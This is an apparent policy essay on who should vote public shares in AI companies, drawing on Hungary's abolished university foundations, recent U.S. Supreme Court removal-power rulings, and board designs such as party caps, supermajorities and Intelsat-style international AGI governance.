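The European Union objected to the boards because a minister could influence how Hungary distributed EU funds while sitting on the board of a university that wanted some. On December 15, 2022, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, suspended about €6.3 billion of Hungary's development funding over corruption risks. It also barred the European Commission from making new funding commitments to the foundations and the institutions they ran. The affected universities could no longer get new grants from Erasmus+, the student exchange programme, or Horizon Europe, which pays for research.

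Hungary made some concessions by extending rules on conflicts of interest and public purchasing to the foundations, and ministers gave up their seats on university boards in early 2023. In December 2024 it notified the Commission of a further law. The Commission decided that the law still did not adequately address conflicts of interest on the boards and kept the measures in place, according to its statement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches of the principles*.

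The penalty was large, but it hurt students and researchers, who lost exchanges and grants, while the trustees kept their positions. A conflict-of-interest rule also solves only part of the problem, because a board can replace a minister with the minister's former adviser, who has no official role in distributing EU money but may be just as loyal.

### What the 2026 election changed

*Hungary*, a survey of the year's legal changes (Wahl, 2026), reports that the Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats on April 12, 2026. That was eight more than it needed for a two-thirds majority. With nine fewer seats, Magyar would still have had a comfortable majority for governing, but he would have needed votes from other parties to change the foundations.

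Parliament amended the constitution on June 15 by 135 votes to 50, with six abstentions. Fidesz and its Christian Democratic ally did not support the amendment, and the far-right Mi Hazánk abstained. The best-known provision, the focus of South China Morning Post's *Hungarian parliament rules out Orban return with 8-year limit for PMs* (2026), limits any prime minister to eight years in office. Klubrádió's *Megszavazták az Alaptörvény-módosítást, Orbán soha többé nem lehet miniszterelnök* reported that the amendment also removed the constitutional obstacle to abolishing the foundations. A new version of the foundations law took effect two weeks later.

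The government dealt first with the foundations that did not run universities. On August 31 a Budapest court published orders striking 14 of them from the register, including MCC's. Népszava reports that their property and debts passed to the state, and that the government valued the property it was recovering at 1,284 billion forints, or about €3.6 billion. Three foundations had managed three-quarters of this (Grica, 2026, *Megszűnik 16 alapítvány*). The Constitutional Court had already rejected a request from Fidesz in the matter.

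The law let non-state founders keep a foundation running under ordinary rules, but none of those registered with the Budapest court asked to. MOL decided to give up its joint foundation with the state, and a large number of shares will return to the company, according to *Döntött a Mol az állammal közös alapítványáról* (Kadlót, 2026). Magyar said that MCC and two other organisations could carry on in another form, but without state money or property.

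The foundations that run universities are due to close on August 1, 2027. They account for most of the rest of the 3,000 billion forints, so Hungary has not yet undone the larger part of the transfer.

The EU gave the new government a strong financial reason to act. In the spring, EU leaders had tied €2.2 billion to steps on academic freedom, and Hungary was expected to phase out the foundations gradually (The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU funding hinges on rule-of-law pledges and reforms* (2026)). On October 13, the Council lifted the 2022 funding curbs, releasing €4.2 billion (Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026)). The rest of the original €6.3 billion had expired. The universities can receive new EU commitments again, but not for the years they missed, because the change is not retroactive (Mugur's *Consiliul UE ridică interdicția de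 finanțare pentru entități maghiare* (2026)).

So the trustees' protection lasted less than five months after the election, partly because of Hungary's electoral system. That system, which Fidesz had redesigned, gives the largest party many extra seats. In 2014 Fidesz won two-thirds of parliament with about 45% of the vote. The same system made it easier for a rival to reach two-thirds. In a more proportional parliament the trustees would probably still be in place, so this kind of entrenchment could last elsewhere.

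### Where the property went

Abolishing the foundations put their property back under politicians' control. One minister, Bálint Ruff, exercised the founder's rights over MCC and decided to end its foundation (Portfolio's *Megvan a dátum* (2026)). The government then divided the recovered property among its ministries, according to Népszava's *Visszavette a Tisza-kormány a megszüntetett kekvák vagyonát, és szétosztotta a tárcák között* (2026). This is a reasonable way to return a stud farm to public ownership. It would have been much more worrying if the property had been a controlling stake in an AI firm, because the new ministers would have gained the power to choose the firm's directors.

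Magyar's majority has removed other protected officials. A further constitutional amendment in July immediately ended the term of the president, whom Fidesz had put in office, and restored an age limit that forced out four Constitutional Court judges. It also reduced the number of laws that require a two-thirds majority, which should make it easier for a future government to reverse Magyar's decisions. Wahl cites the legal adviser Gábor Spuller, who warns that the EU should ask whether Hungary is rebuilding independent institutions, not only whether the old violations have stopped.

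Supporters of the new government see these changes as repairs, and they have a strong case. But any party with two-thirds of the seats could do the same to honest trustees. A two-thirds rule protects trustees from an ordinary majority, whatever its motives, but hardly protects them from a two-thirds majority.

### Who fills the empty seats

Protection from removal covers a loyalist as much as a good trustee. The law can allow trustees to be removed for misconduct, but one who always votes the way a former prime minister would like may never break a rule. Whether a board becomes a check on power or a way for a defeated party to keep it therefore depends largely on who chooses the first trustees and their successors.

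Suppose seven trustees hold the public's shares in an AI firm. A defeated government chose all seven, and their terms expire at regular intervals. If there are *n* trustees with terms of *T* years, and a majority is *m*, a new government that fills each vacancy will have chosen a majority after

*m* × *T* / *n* years.

The last column of the table shows the opposite danger. It gives the number of seats one party would fill on a board that others had chosen if the party governed for 16 years, as Orbán did.

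| Length of term | Years until a new government has chosen four of the seven | Seats filled by one party during 16 years in office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 years | 4 | All 7 |
| 14 years | 8 | All 7 |
| Life (25 years on average) | About 14 | 4 or 5 |

Short staggered terms let an election change the board fairly soon, but they let a party that keeps winning take over every seat. Long terms slow both. Seven years seems a sensible compromise for a country where governments change often. In the United States, a two-term president who filled each vacancy would have appointed a majority after four years and all seven trustees before leaving.

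These figures apply only if the government fills the vacancies. If the trustees choose their own successors, as in Hungary, four loyalists can keep choosing loyalists even with term limits. Their loyalty might fade, since a party out of office has fewer rewards to offer, but that could take a generation, and a new government would have no way to speed it up.

Outsiders could nominate the trustees instead. Senior judges might name two, universities two, and scientific academies or professional bodies the rest, so that no government could choose a majority. This would work well at first, because these institutions have different interests and their own reputations to protect. But a government could gradually take control of the nominators, and through them the trust. In Hungary, by 2022, nominations reserved for universities would often have gone to institutions whose boards the government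 had already chosen. A law could reduce this risk by having many nominators, each naming no more than one trustee. The public might then question why unelected people should control such an important company.

A ban on office-holders is simpler, and courts can enforce it. It would have kept Judit Varga and János Lázár off the boards while they were ministers. It could also cover people who had left office within the past year, as the rule for AIG's directors did. However, a ban can't exclude everyone close to a leader. It probably wouldn't have excluded the historian Mária Schmidt, a long-standing ally of Orbán's who was linked to one of the foundations that closed. A law that tried to exclude all friends and donors of politicians would lead to many disputes and might leave few eligible people who understood business or government.

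The first parliament elected after the trust is created could also vote once, soon after the election, on whether to keep each original trustee. Those it kept would then have full protection. A government that expected this vote would have a reason to choose trustees its opponents could accept, since it might lose the election. The vote would achieve nothing if the same party won again. A new majority could also reject every trustee and install its own supporters, so it should be able to remove trustees but not choose their replacements, who would come from the outside nominators.

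Preventing the founding government from filling every seat for a full term would also help. If the first seven trustees had terms of one year, two years and so on up to seven, one seat would open each year. A stricter rule would let the trust start work only after the next election, so the party writing the rules could not be sure who would benefit from them. But until then, ministers would keep the shares, or the government would have to delay buying them.

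None of these features is very strong alone, but some of them cover each other's weaknesses. Outside nominations make a term limit meaningful, and staggered terms give the public time to notice if a government is taking over the nominators. A review by the next parliament can deal with loyalists whom a ban on office-holders failed to exclude. (Reserving seats for different parties is another option, with its own difficulties.)

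The delay is more serious with an AI firm than with a university. Even with seven-year terms, trustees loyal to a defeated government could keep their majority for almost four years. If they held most of the firm's votes, they could keep choosing its directors. The new government would still have its contracts and regulators, but the defeated party would keep influence over a technology that might help it return to power. With decisive AI, voters might not get another free election in which to produce a majority as large as Magyar's.

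A smaller stake would reduce this risk, because trustees who could block some decisions but not choose the firm's leaders would be much less useful to a defeated party.

A new government also needs a way to replace a captured board without abolishing the trust. Hungary's law gave Magyar no easy way to replace the trustees and keep the foundations, so he closed the foundations and the ministries took their property. A law for an AI trust could instead let a panel of judges dismiss the whole board if it had repeatedly acted for a political party, and let the outside nominators choose a new one. The standard of proof would have to be high, because a government with friends on the courts could misuse this power too. But if the law offers no remedy short of abolition, a new government must either keep its predecessor's trustees or take the shares itself.

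## Can American law create a shareholder the president does not control?

Congress may be unable to protect a federal shareholder from the president at all, whereas Hungary protected its trustees so well that the next government had to abolish their foundations. On June 29, 2026, eleven days after Senator Sanders introduced his bill, the Supreme Court ruled that a president may dismiss the heads of agencies with executive power for any reason. The Court struck down a clause that allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Sanders's bill uses the same words to protect the members of its Independent Commission for Democratic AI.

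### How the Federal Trade Commission lost its protection

In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). He didn't accuse either of misconduct, but told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The lower courts sided with her because of Humphrey's Executor, a 1935 decision about President Roosevelt's firing of an FTC commissioner. In that case the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law that protects commissioners from being removed without cause.

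In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices overruled that decision. Chief Justice John Roberts began from Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. He reasoned that no president can carry out every law without other officials' help, and that the president must be able to dismiss those officials in order to answer to voters for what they do. He relied on a debate in 1789, when the First Congress accepted that presidents could dismiss the heads of departments, and on a 1926 ruling about a postmaster in Portland, Oregon.

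The 1935 decision had avoided this reasoning by describing the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts answered that the agency writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues for penalties, and that all of this is executive power. Under his opinion, Congress may still protect officials from removal if they exercise no executive power.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the Constitution mentions no power to dismiss officials except by impeachment and leaves the creation of offices to Congress. She argued that the Congress of 1789 debated whether the Senate had to agree to a dismissal, not whether a law could limit the reasons for one. She cited scholars who broadly favour the majority's view of the presidency but accept her reading of that debate. She also noted that since 1887 Congress had limited the reasons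 for dismissing commissioners, in laws signed by presidents of both parties.

Her history is persuasive, but anyone designing a federal shareholder now has to work with the majority's rule.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) to leave Lisa Cook in her job as a Federal Reserve governor. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over alleged false statements on mortgage documents. The Court held that he first had to explain the evidence to her and give her a chance to respond. It also held that the "cause" for dismissing a governor must show real unfitness for the job, not just a wish for someone more agreeable.

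Besides ruling on procedure, the Supreme Court held that the Fed governors' protection from removal is constitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Trump, who promised further action against Cook, therefore understated the ruling when he called it "strictly procedural" (Semafor, *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor*). The law firm Paul Weiss reports that only Justice Clarence Thomas would have struck down the protection. The other three dissenters objected to a sweeping opinion so early in the case.

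Roberts used history to justify the difference. The First Bank of the United States, founded in 1791, and its successor were forerunners of the Federal Reserve, and Congress had kept both largely free of presidential control so that politicians could not manipulate the currency. Justice Elena Kagan had already doubted this difference when the Court hinted at it in 2025. She wrote that the Federal Reserve's independence rests on the same constitutional foundations as that of other agencies, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025).

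The First and Second Banks are weak precedents for Sanders's plan. The government owned part of the First Bank, but private stockholders chose its directors. At the Second Bank, the president could remove only five of the 25 directors. These rules were meant to protect a partly public company from its public shareholder, whereas Sanders wants a public shareholder that is strong enough to overrule private companies and is itself protected from the president.

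### Is voting a share an executive power?

The Supreme Court has not decided whether a federal official who votes shares in a private company exercises executive power. One can reasonably argue that the official does not, because any private investor can vote shares. Unlike the FTC, the commission could not fine anyone, write rules for the industry or sue a company for breaking the law. Holding half the votes would not guarantee that it wins a shareholder vote.

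But Roberts treated carrying out a congressional mandate against private parties as executive power, and the commission would have such a mandate. It would have to use its votes to advance five public goals. The bill would also override any company charter or state law that stood in the way of the commission's directors, a power no ordinary shareholder has. The commission's role sounds a lot like governing, since the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says it would block corporate decisions that hurt Americans and push for policies that help them.

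The closest precedent also supports this conclusion. When the Philippines was an American territory, its legislature created a coal company in which the government owned most of the shares. The law gave the government's votes to a committee of the governor-general and the leaders of the two legislative chambers. In 1928 the Supreme Court ruled that the legislators could not cast those votes, because choosing the managers of a business in which the government has an interest is an executive act. The case concerned the law governing the territory and the role of legislators, not protection from dismissal. But the ruling makes it hard to argue that the government acts only as an investor, and not as an executive, when it elects directors.

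So the commission would probably exercise executive power, though this is a prediction. A fund with a small stake, ordinary votes and no duty except to earn money would be more likely to escape the rule, but much less able to stop a dangerous model.

Moving the commission into the legislative branch would not solve the problem. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that agencies of Congress may fall outside the new rule. Such agencies can investigate and advise, but the 1928 ruling suggests they could not vote the shares.

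### Dismissing the commissioners who vote the wrong way

Suppose the president wants to replace an AI company's chief executive. Three of the seven commissioners agree and four do not. If the president can dismiss commissioners at will, dismissing two of the four leaves a majority of three to two. In general, if *o* commissioners oppose the president and *a* agree, with *a* at least one, the president has to dismiss

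*o* − *a* + 1.

Replacements would have to come from the congressional leaders' lists and win the Senate's consent, which could take months. They would serve only the rest of the dismissed members' terms. While the seats were empty, the remaining commissioners might vote the shares, unless the law required a larger quorum. The FTC had only two commissioners left when the Court ruled on its case.

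Requiring more members for a vote would also let the president dismiss enough commissioners to stop the rest from voting. In the imaginary company where the state holds 50 votes, the founders 30 and other investors 20, the founders would win any vote held without the state. Under Delaware's default rules, the meeting could not go ahead without more than half the votes present, so the existing directors would stay. Either result would be a valuable favour to the company's leaders.

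The president usually would not need to dismiss anyone. The Supreme Court observed in 1935 that an official who serves at another person's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence". A commissioner who had seen two colleagues dismissed would probably follow the president's wishes without being told to.

If a court struck down the commissioners' protection, the rest of the Act would probably survive. In earlier cases the U.S. Supreme Court removed the invalid clause and left the agency in place. The companies would then have handed half their shares to a commission that was designed to be independent but that the president controlled. If Congress tried to take back the votes, the president could veto the bill. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, warned of the same problem with the powers of existing agencies. Congress can grant a power by a simple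 majority but may need two-thirds of both houses to recover it. A safer law would state that the shares lose their votes if a court strikes down the commissioners' protection.

### Who else could hold the shares?

Much depends on who counts as an "officer of the United States", which broadly means anyone who holds a continuing government post with significant authority under federal law. The president must nominate senior officers and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may let the president, a department head or a court appoint junior ones. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that congressional leaders could not choose members of the Federal Election Commission. The lists in Sanders's bill might raise a similar objection.

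| Holder of the shares | What is settled | What is conjecture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission in the Treasury | Congress cannot protect its members if they exercise executive power | Voting the shares probably is executive power |
| Private trust | An owner can give shares to one | Whether Congress can make companies do so |
| Federally chartered corporation | A private label does not make it private | Whether it escapes presidential control if the government chooses few of its directors |
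| Copy of the Federal Reserve | The Federal Reserve's own protection is valid | Whether a new AI body could share it, which is unlikely |
| The states | The president cannot dismiss state officials | How many federal conditions the shares could carry |
| Citizens | A private shareholder holds no federal office | Whether trustees elected by citizens would hold one |

### A private trust

A trust deed could set the trustees' terms and let a judge, instead of the president, remove them for misconduct. The AIG trustees had such a deed, but they held shares for the Treasury under a temporary arrangement. If Congress created a permanent trust, filled it with shares collected as a tax and told its trustees to pursue public goals, a court might well treat them as federal officers. Universities and professional bodies could then no longer choose the trustees, even though having outsiders choose them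 might keep the trust balanced.

Congress could try letting a court appoint junior officers to vote the government's shares. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a court-appointed prosecutor's protection from dismissal. That decision may not survive for long. *A President Unbound*, an article published by the California Law Review, argues that the ruling on the FTC effectively overruled other precedents too. Even if the decision survives, it might not cover people who vote half the shares in several AI companies with no superior to direct them, because they would hardly look like junior officers.

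A company's voluntary gift would be much easier to defend. OpenAI could put the 5% it has offered into a charitable trust without the government owning the shares. The trustees would be private citizens, and state attorneys general, who supervise charities, could ask a court to enforce the trust's terms. The private trustees of Anthropic's trust can already elect most of that company's board.

Forcing companies to give shares to private trustees would raise a different objection, that it gives public power to private people. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law partly on that ground, because it let some coal producers and miners set working hours and wages for the rest of their industry. A law that let trustees pursue federal goals at other shareholders' expense might face the same challenge, but it would be easier to defend if it gave them only the rights of an ordinary shareholder.

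### A corporation with a federal charter

Congress has chartered many organisations that the president doesn't run. Roberts mentions the Boy Scouts, Georgetown University and a society of florists. None of them exists to exercise power over other companies on the public's behalf.

Amtrak, whose board the government mostly appoints, is a better comparison. Under its governing statute, Amtrak is not a government agency, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that it is part of the government for First Amendment purposes. In 2015 the Court also treated Amtrak as governmental when considering whether Congress could give it a role in regulating other railways. Courts would probably treat a corporation set up to hold AI shares the same way if the president chose most of its board, and its directors might then lose any protection from dismissal.

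Congress could let the government choose only three of the corporation's seven directors and let unions, universities and consumer groups choose the rest. The president could not then fill a majority of the seats, and the corporation might count as private. No case shows that this would work for a body created by Congress to carry out public goals with taxed shares. If the corporation's powers went beyond those of a normal shareholder, opponents could also use the 1936 decision against it.

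### A copy of the Federal Reserve

A law could closely copy the Federal Reserve's structure, with seven governors on staggered 14-year terms, a budget outside Congress's control and regional bodies owned by private firms. But the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Reserve's protection against removal without cause because of a tradition of independent monetary policy, and a body that chooses directors for AI companies falls outside that tradition. Jones Day's *SCOTUS except for Federal Reserve Board for-cause removal provisions governing independent agencies* (2026) calls the protection narrow and notes that important questions remain about how much executive power the Federal Reserve itself may exercise.

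Giving the shares to the Federal Reserve itself would be a cleverer attempt, because its governors already have protection from removal and know how to keep market secrets. But Sotomayor asks what happens if Congress adds functions that the early banks never had, and the majority doesn't answer. A lawsuit over AI shares could therefore endanger the independence of monetary policy. The central bank would also part-own companies whose share prices react to its interest-rate decisions.

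### The states

The president cannot dismiss a governor or the manager of a state pension fund, so state ownership avoids the new rule more convincingly than any federal commission. Congress could collect the shares and give them outright to the states in proportion to population. California has about 12% of the population, so if the states together held half of a company, it would have about 6% of the votes, and no single governor could control the firm.

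Congress cannot order state officials to run a federal programme, so each state would have to be free to refuse the shares. Congress would also have to give up control of the shares it gave away. In the 1980s, it leased two Washington airports to a regional authority created by Virginia and the District of Columbia, on condition that a board of nine members of Congress could veto the authority's major decisions. The Supreme Court struck down that board in 1991. A federal veto over how states voted their AI shares could fail for a similar reason. If Congress imposed detailed goals instead, opponents could argue that state officials were carrying out federal law beyond the president's control.

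State officials also have party loyalties and depend on federal money. If the president's party governed states with 60% of the population, those states would hold 30% of the company's votes. But some governors would refuse to vote as the president wished, and persuading or threatening many separately elected people would be considerably harder than dismissing two commissioners.

### Citizens

If every citizen owned shares directly, the president would have no official to dismiss. The main constitutional dispute would be over how the government got the shares, since Somin's objection to taking them without compensation would apply no matter who received them.

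Few citizens would vote their own shares, so they could elect trustees to do it for them. But the Constitution does not allow popular elections for federal officers, so this would be lawful only if the trustees counted as private agents, like the directors of an investment fund. That seems plausible if citizens truly own the shares and can assign their votes to someone else, but no court has ruled on such an arrangement.

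Each citizen could instead choose among competing private organisations, such as a union, a church or an AI safety group, to cast their votes. An organisation that gave in to the president could lose its members' votes to a rival. Congress would still have to decide who casts the votes of people who never chose. If it gave them to a federal agency, the president would probably control most of the stake.

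## Would multi-party boards and supermajority rules stop one faction from taking control?

Even if Congress cannot protect a federal shareholder's members from dismissal, it could limit how many of them come from one party. It could also require more votes for a decision than any one party holds. Senator Sanders's bill does only the first, capping each party at four of the seven seats.

### Four votes out of seven

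Suppose the president's party holds four seats on the commission and the other party holds three. Replacing an AI company's directors by simple majority takes four votes, so the president's party can do it even if the other three commissioners object.

A supermajority rule of five votes would change the result. If a decision needs *k* votes and one party can hold at most *c* seats, that party must find at least

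*k* − *c*

votes elsewhere. With a cap of four seats, it needs no outside votes under a four-vote rule, one under a five-vote rule and two under a six-vote rule. The cap therefore forces the parties to cooperate only if the law also demands more votes than one party can have.

If a decision needs *k* votes on a body with *n* members, any *n* − *k* + 1 members can block it. On a seven-member commission with a five-vote rule, it takes three commissioners to block a decision, so all three opposition commissioners would have to stay united. The president would need to win over only one of them, perhaps by promising a better job. A six-vote rule would be harder to get around, but any two commissioners could then block a decision, so an AI company that wanted to avoid interference would have to persuade only two.

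Sanders's bill in the U.S. Senate specifies neither a quorum (the number of members who must take part for a decision to count) nor the number of votes needed for a decision. Another bill in the same Congress, for a commission to study a sovereign wealth fund, defines a quorum as a majority of the commission's members.

When a law doesn't set a commission's quorum or voting rules, courts usually follow an old common-law rule that a majority of the members makes a quorum and a majority of that quorum can act. The Supreme Court applied this rule to the Federal Trade Commission in 1967, accepting a finding that only two of the five commissioners had supported. Under the same rule, four members of Sanders's commission would have to attend and three could decide, so fewer than half of the commissioners could choose how to vote half the shares in OpenAI.

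### Empty seats and friendly independents

Vacancies can let one party meet a supermajority requirement alone if the law sets the threshold as a fraction of the members in office. The table shows whether four commissioners from the president's party could act alone as opposition seats become vacant.

| Seats filled (president's party–opposition) | Majority of serving members | Two-thirds of serving members | Five votes, whatever the vacancies |
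| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4–3 | Yes | No, they need one more vote | No, they need one more vote |
| 4–2 | Yes | Yes | No, they need one more vote |
| 4–1 | Yes | Yes | No, and the one opponent has a veto |
| 4–0 | Yes | Yes | No, and nobody else can act either |

A two-thirds majority of a seven-member commission is five votes, but it falls to four if one seat is empty. A single vacancy among the president's opponents would therefore give the president's party, with its four seats, full control. A fixed requirement of five votes avoids this. A president who dismissed all three opponents would still be one vote short, and the commission could not act until a fifth member joined.

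Seats could become vacant without the president dismissing anyone. The bill gives the president 30 days to nominate someone after receiving a list, but it doesn't require congressional leaders to send a list or the Senate to vote. It also doesn't stagger the five-year terms or let commissioners stay until their successors take office. If the first seven commissioners started together, every seat could become vacant on the same day five years later.

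The quorum matters too. If the law required five members to be present, three opponents could prevent a decision by staying away. With a quorum of four, the president's party could meet without them.

Appointing independents is another way around a cap, because the bill limits the number of members from any one party but does not reserve seats for the opposition. Four Republicans and three independents would satisfy it. Under a five-vote rule, one independent who privately agreed with the president would give the four Republicans the fifth vote they needed.

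No more than four of the eight members of the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights may belong to one party. *Partisan Balance With Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018) describes how two Republican members re-registered as independents in 2003 and 2004. President George W. Bush then appointed two more Republicans, so six of the eight members were Republicans or had recently been. The Justice Department's lawyers approved, reasoning that only the other members' affiliation at the time of a new appointment mattered.

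Congress could make this harder by reserving three seats for people who had belonged to the main opposing party for at least five years. It could also have the Senate confirm a substitute to take over each commissioner's seat if it became vacant. Neither measure would help much against a president who could dismiss the substitutes as well.

### Do party limits produce real opponents?

Feinstein and Hemel's article is the best evidence on whether presidents fill the other party's seats with allies. A 1976 report for a Senate committee concluded that they did. One Democrat whom President Nixon appointed to the communications regulator had given $1,100 to Nixon's re-election campaign.

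Feinstein and Hemel collected data on 578 people whom six presidents appointed between 1979 and 2014 to 23 agencies with party limits. They estimated each person's political views from personal campaign donations. They then compared appointees from the president's party with those from the other party, and both groups with the president.

Over the whole period, presidents generally chose real opponents. The effect was modest until the early 1990s, while a Republican president could still find plenty of conservative Democrats, and much stronger from the mid-1990s. Feinstein and Hemel think the main reason is that the parties had sorted themselves by ideology, leaving few qualified people who belonged to one party and agreed with the other. The gap between presidents and their appointees from the other party was no larger when that party held the Senate, which is evidence against the alternative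 explanation that an opposition-controlled Senate forces presidents to choose real opponents.

Independents were also rarer than the loophole might suggest. They filled only seven of the 216 seats that the president's own party could not take, and most of the seven had ties to the other party. (The Commission on Civil Rights is not in these figures, because it has no regulatory power.)

This is encouraging for Sanders's commission, but no agency in the data controlled anything comparable to half of the AI industry, and a president might try much harder to find a friendly independent when so much power was at stake. The article also measures who sat on the agencies, not what they decided. Three real opponents on a seven-member commission would still lose 4–3 under a simple majority, although they would see the commission's papers and could warn Congress.

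Party limits have a less obvious benefit after an election. If a defeated party had filled all seven seats on a board where one seat opens each year, the new president would need four years to appoint a majority. If a cap had held that party to four seats and the new president's party already had three, replacing any one of the four would be enough. When the seats expire in random order, the average wait is

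(7 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 1.6 years.

A cap therefore makes it harder for a defeated party to keep control through its appointees, as Orbán's party tried to do in Hungary.

### The Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces American campaign finance law, combines a party limit with a supermajority rule. It has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and important decisions need four votes, so neither party can use the commission against the other without at least one vote from outside the party.

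The FEC has also spent much of its time unable to act. In WBHM's *The Federal Election Commission is down to 2 members*, former FEC lawyer Adav Noti complains that it often deadlocked and achieved little of value even with every seat filled. Former commissioners disagree about the cause. *The Senate confirmed three people to the Federal Election Commission*, a New York Times report on an earlier return of the quorum, quotes one Republican who blamed the bipartisan structure. Others, including a fellow Republican, blamed some Republican members' lack of interest in enforcing the law against anyone. Both explanations can be true, since the structure lets members who want no enforcement block it.

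The Federal Election Commission (FEC) fell below four members on May 1, 2025. President Trump nominated nobody for more than nine months, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question*. Campaign finance law stayed in force, but the commission could not hold hearings, issue rules or enforce it, as Garrett (2025) explains in a report for Congress. The commission also told a court that it could not authorise its own defence in a lawsuit (Federal Election Commission, 2026).

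By early December 2026 the FEC had only two members left, both Democrats, and more than 300 cases were waiting. Nearly a third of these were close to the five-year limit for bringing a case (Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). A Senate committee had just approved two Republican nominees on a party-line vote. If the full Senate confirms them, the FEC will have four members, and because every important decision needs four votes, each will have to be unanimous.

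The FEC's rules prevented one party from capturing it, but they also let a president disable it by doing nothing. A five-vote rule on Sanders's commission would have the same weakness. The political sorting that Feinstein and Hemel describe probably makes that weakness worse, because real opponents are more likely to deadlock than allies who belong to different parties.

### Germany's one-third rule

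Party limits rely on politicians from different parties to check each other. German law also guards against control by politicians as a group. Politicians and other people close to the state held 34 of the 77 seats on the television council of ZDF, a national public broadcaster. In 2009 the director-general wanted to renew the contract of the editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender. Renewal needed nine of the 14 votes on a smaller supervisory board, where conservative politicians led the opposition to it. The vote was 7–7, and Brender lost the job.

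The dispute led to a case at Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2014), which ruled that people who belong to the state or are close to it may hold no more than a third of the seats on each board. It also ruled that the executive may not have a controlling influence over who fills the other seats, and that the law must bar people with certain ties to the state from holding them. The court based the ruling on the constitutional freedom of broadcasting (Zur, 2014, *Judicial review applications against ZDF Inter-State Agreement largely successful*).

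The states responded by cutting the television council to 60 members, 20 of them from politics or government (Moritz 2015, *Public Media in Germany*). Under the old rules, the state's 34 representatives needed five more votes for a majority of 39. Under the new rules, its 20 representatives need 11 more for a majority of 31.

On a seven-member commission for AI shares, limiting people close to the state to one-third of the seats would allow two such members. They would need two other votes under a simple majority and three under a five-vote rule. The limit would protect against decisions that suit both parties, which a party limit cannot do. For example, Republicans and Democrats might agree to let the intelligence agencies use a model in ways that many citizens would oppose.

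The rule would be hard to copy in the United States. If the commissioners counted as senior federal officers, the president would have to appoint them, and the German court's second condition forbids that kind of executive control. The rule would fit better in a private trust or a body owned by the states. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as close to the state, and a party donor is harder to classify than a serving minister.

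### Shared control of an AI project

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends dividing authority over advanced AI in several ways. AI companies would have strong independent boards. Contracts between companies and governments would let either side veto especially dangerous projects or uses. For the army, the paper suggests requiring several people to approve orders to large groups of AI weapons, with more approvals for bigger changes to the weapons' objectives, and letting a court veto unlawful orders.

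The approvals and the court's veto would cover orders given after the army had bought a model, which shareholders cannot control.

Forethought has also looked at how governments could share control. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on Intelsat, an international organisation that countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States had by far the best technology and started with 60.1% of the votes, but its partners still had some influence. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which required at least some European support. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it permanently.

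Members made most decisions unanimously, so the rules were rarely tested. The requirement may have encouraged the Americans to compromise before a vote, or members may have had few serious disagreements about satellites.

In a note that its author calls work in progress, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat to AI that could do almost all economically useful work. There would be nine founding countries, and votes would follow ownership:

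| Owner | Share of ownership |
| --- | --- |
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that agree not to train the most advanced models themselves | 10% |
| Later buyers | 23% |

The United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, including those on the model's basic rules, its deployment and the release of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. To pass these, the United States would need another 14.7% of the votes and the agreement of five of the other eight founders.

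The second condition is important, but the draft treaty in the appendix leaves it out. Without it, the United States could get all the extra votes it needed from later buyers, even if every other founder were opposed. It might not even need extra votes at first, because the 23% would go on sale in stages. Before any of it sold, only 77 of every 100 shares would have owners, and the United States would hold 52 of those, or 67.5%, slightly more than two-thirds. Companies could also buy shares but would get no votes. If they bought 22 of the 23, and the two-thirds rule counted only voting shares, the United States would again have two-thirds alone. To stop it from reaching two-thirds alone in these ways, the treaty would have to require two-thirds of a fixed total, as the rule for vacancies does.

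The proposal also backs up its voting rules with technology. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. All nine would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. A leader who lost a vote could still ignore the result, but would find it harder to run the model without the parts the others hold.

A domestic commission could use the same encryption, but it could not easily be as independent as the partners, because an American president can't appoint or dismiss the government of Canada.

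### Who wins a deadlock

If the commissioners who vote the state's shares deadlock, the company's managers carry on, just as a campaign under investigation goes unpunished when the FEC deadlocks. The state's shares may not count, or they may count as abstentions. Either way, the existing directors will probably stay, and so will the chief executive they chose.

Suppose the president wants to remove a chief executive who has refused to help watch political opponents. Under a five-vote rule, three opposition commissioners can block the removal. Now suppose the chief executive has secretly agreed to help, and the opposition finds out. Its three commissioners want to remove the chief executive but need two more votes, and the president's four commissioners refuse. The rule protects whoever already runs the company, whether that person is resisting the president or helping.

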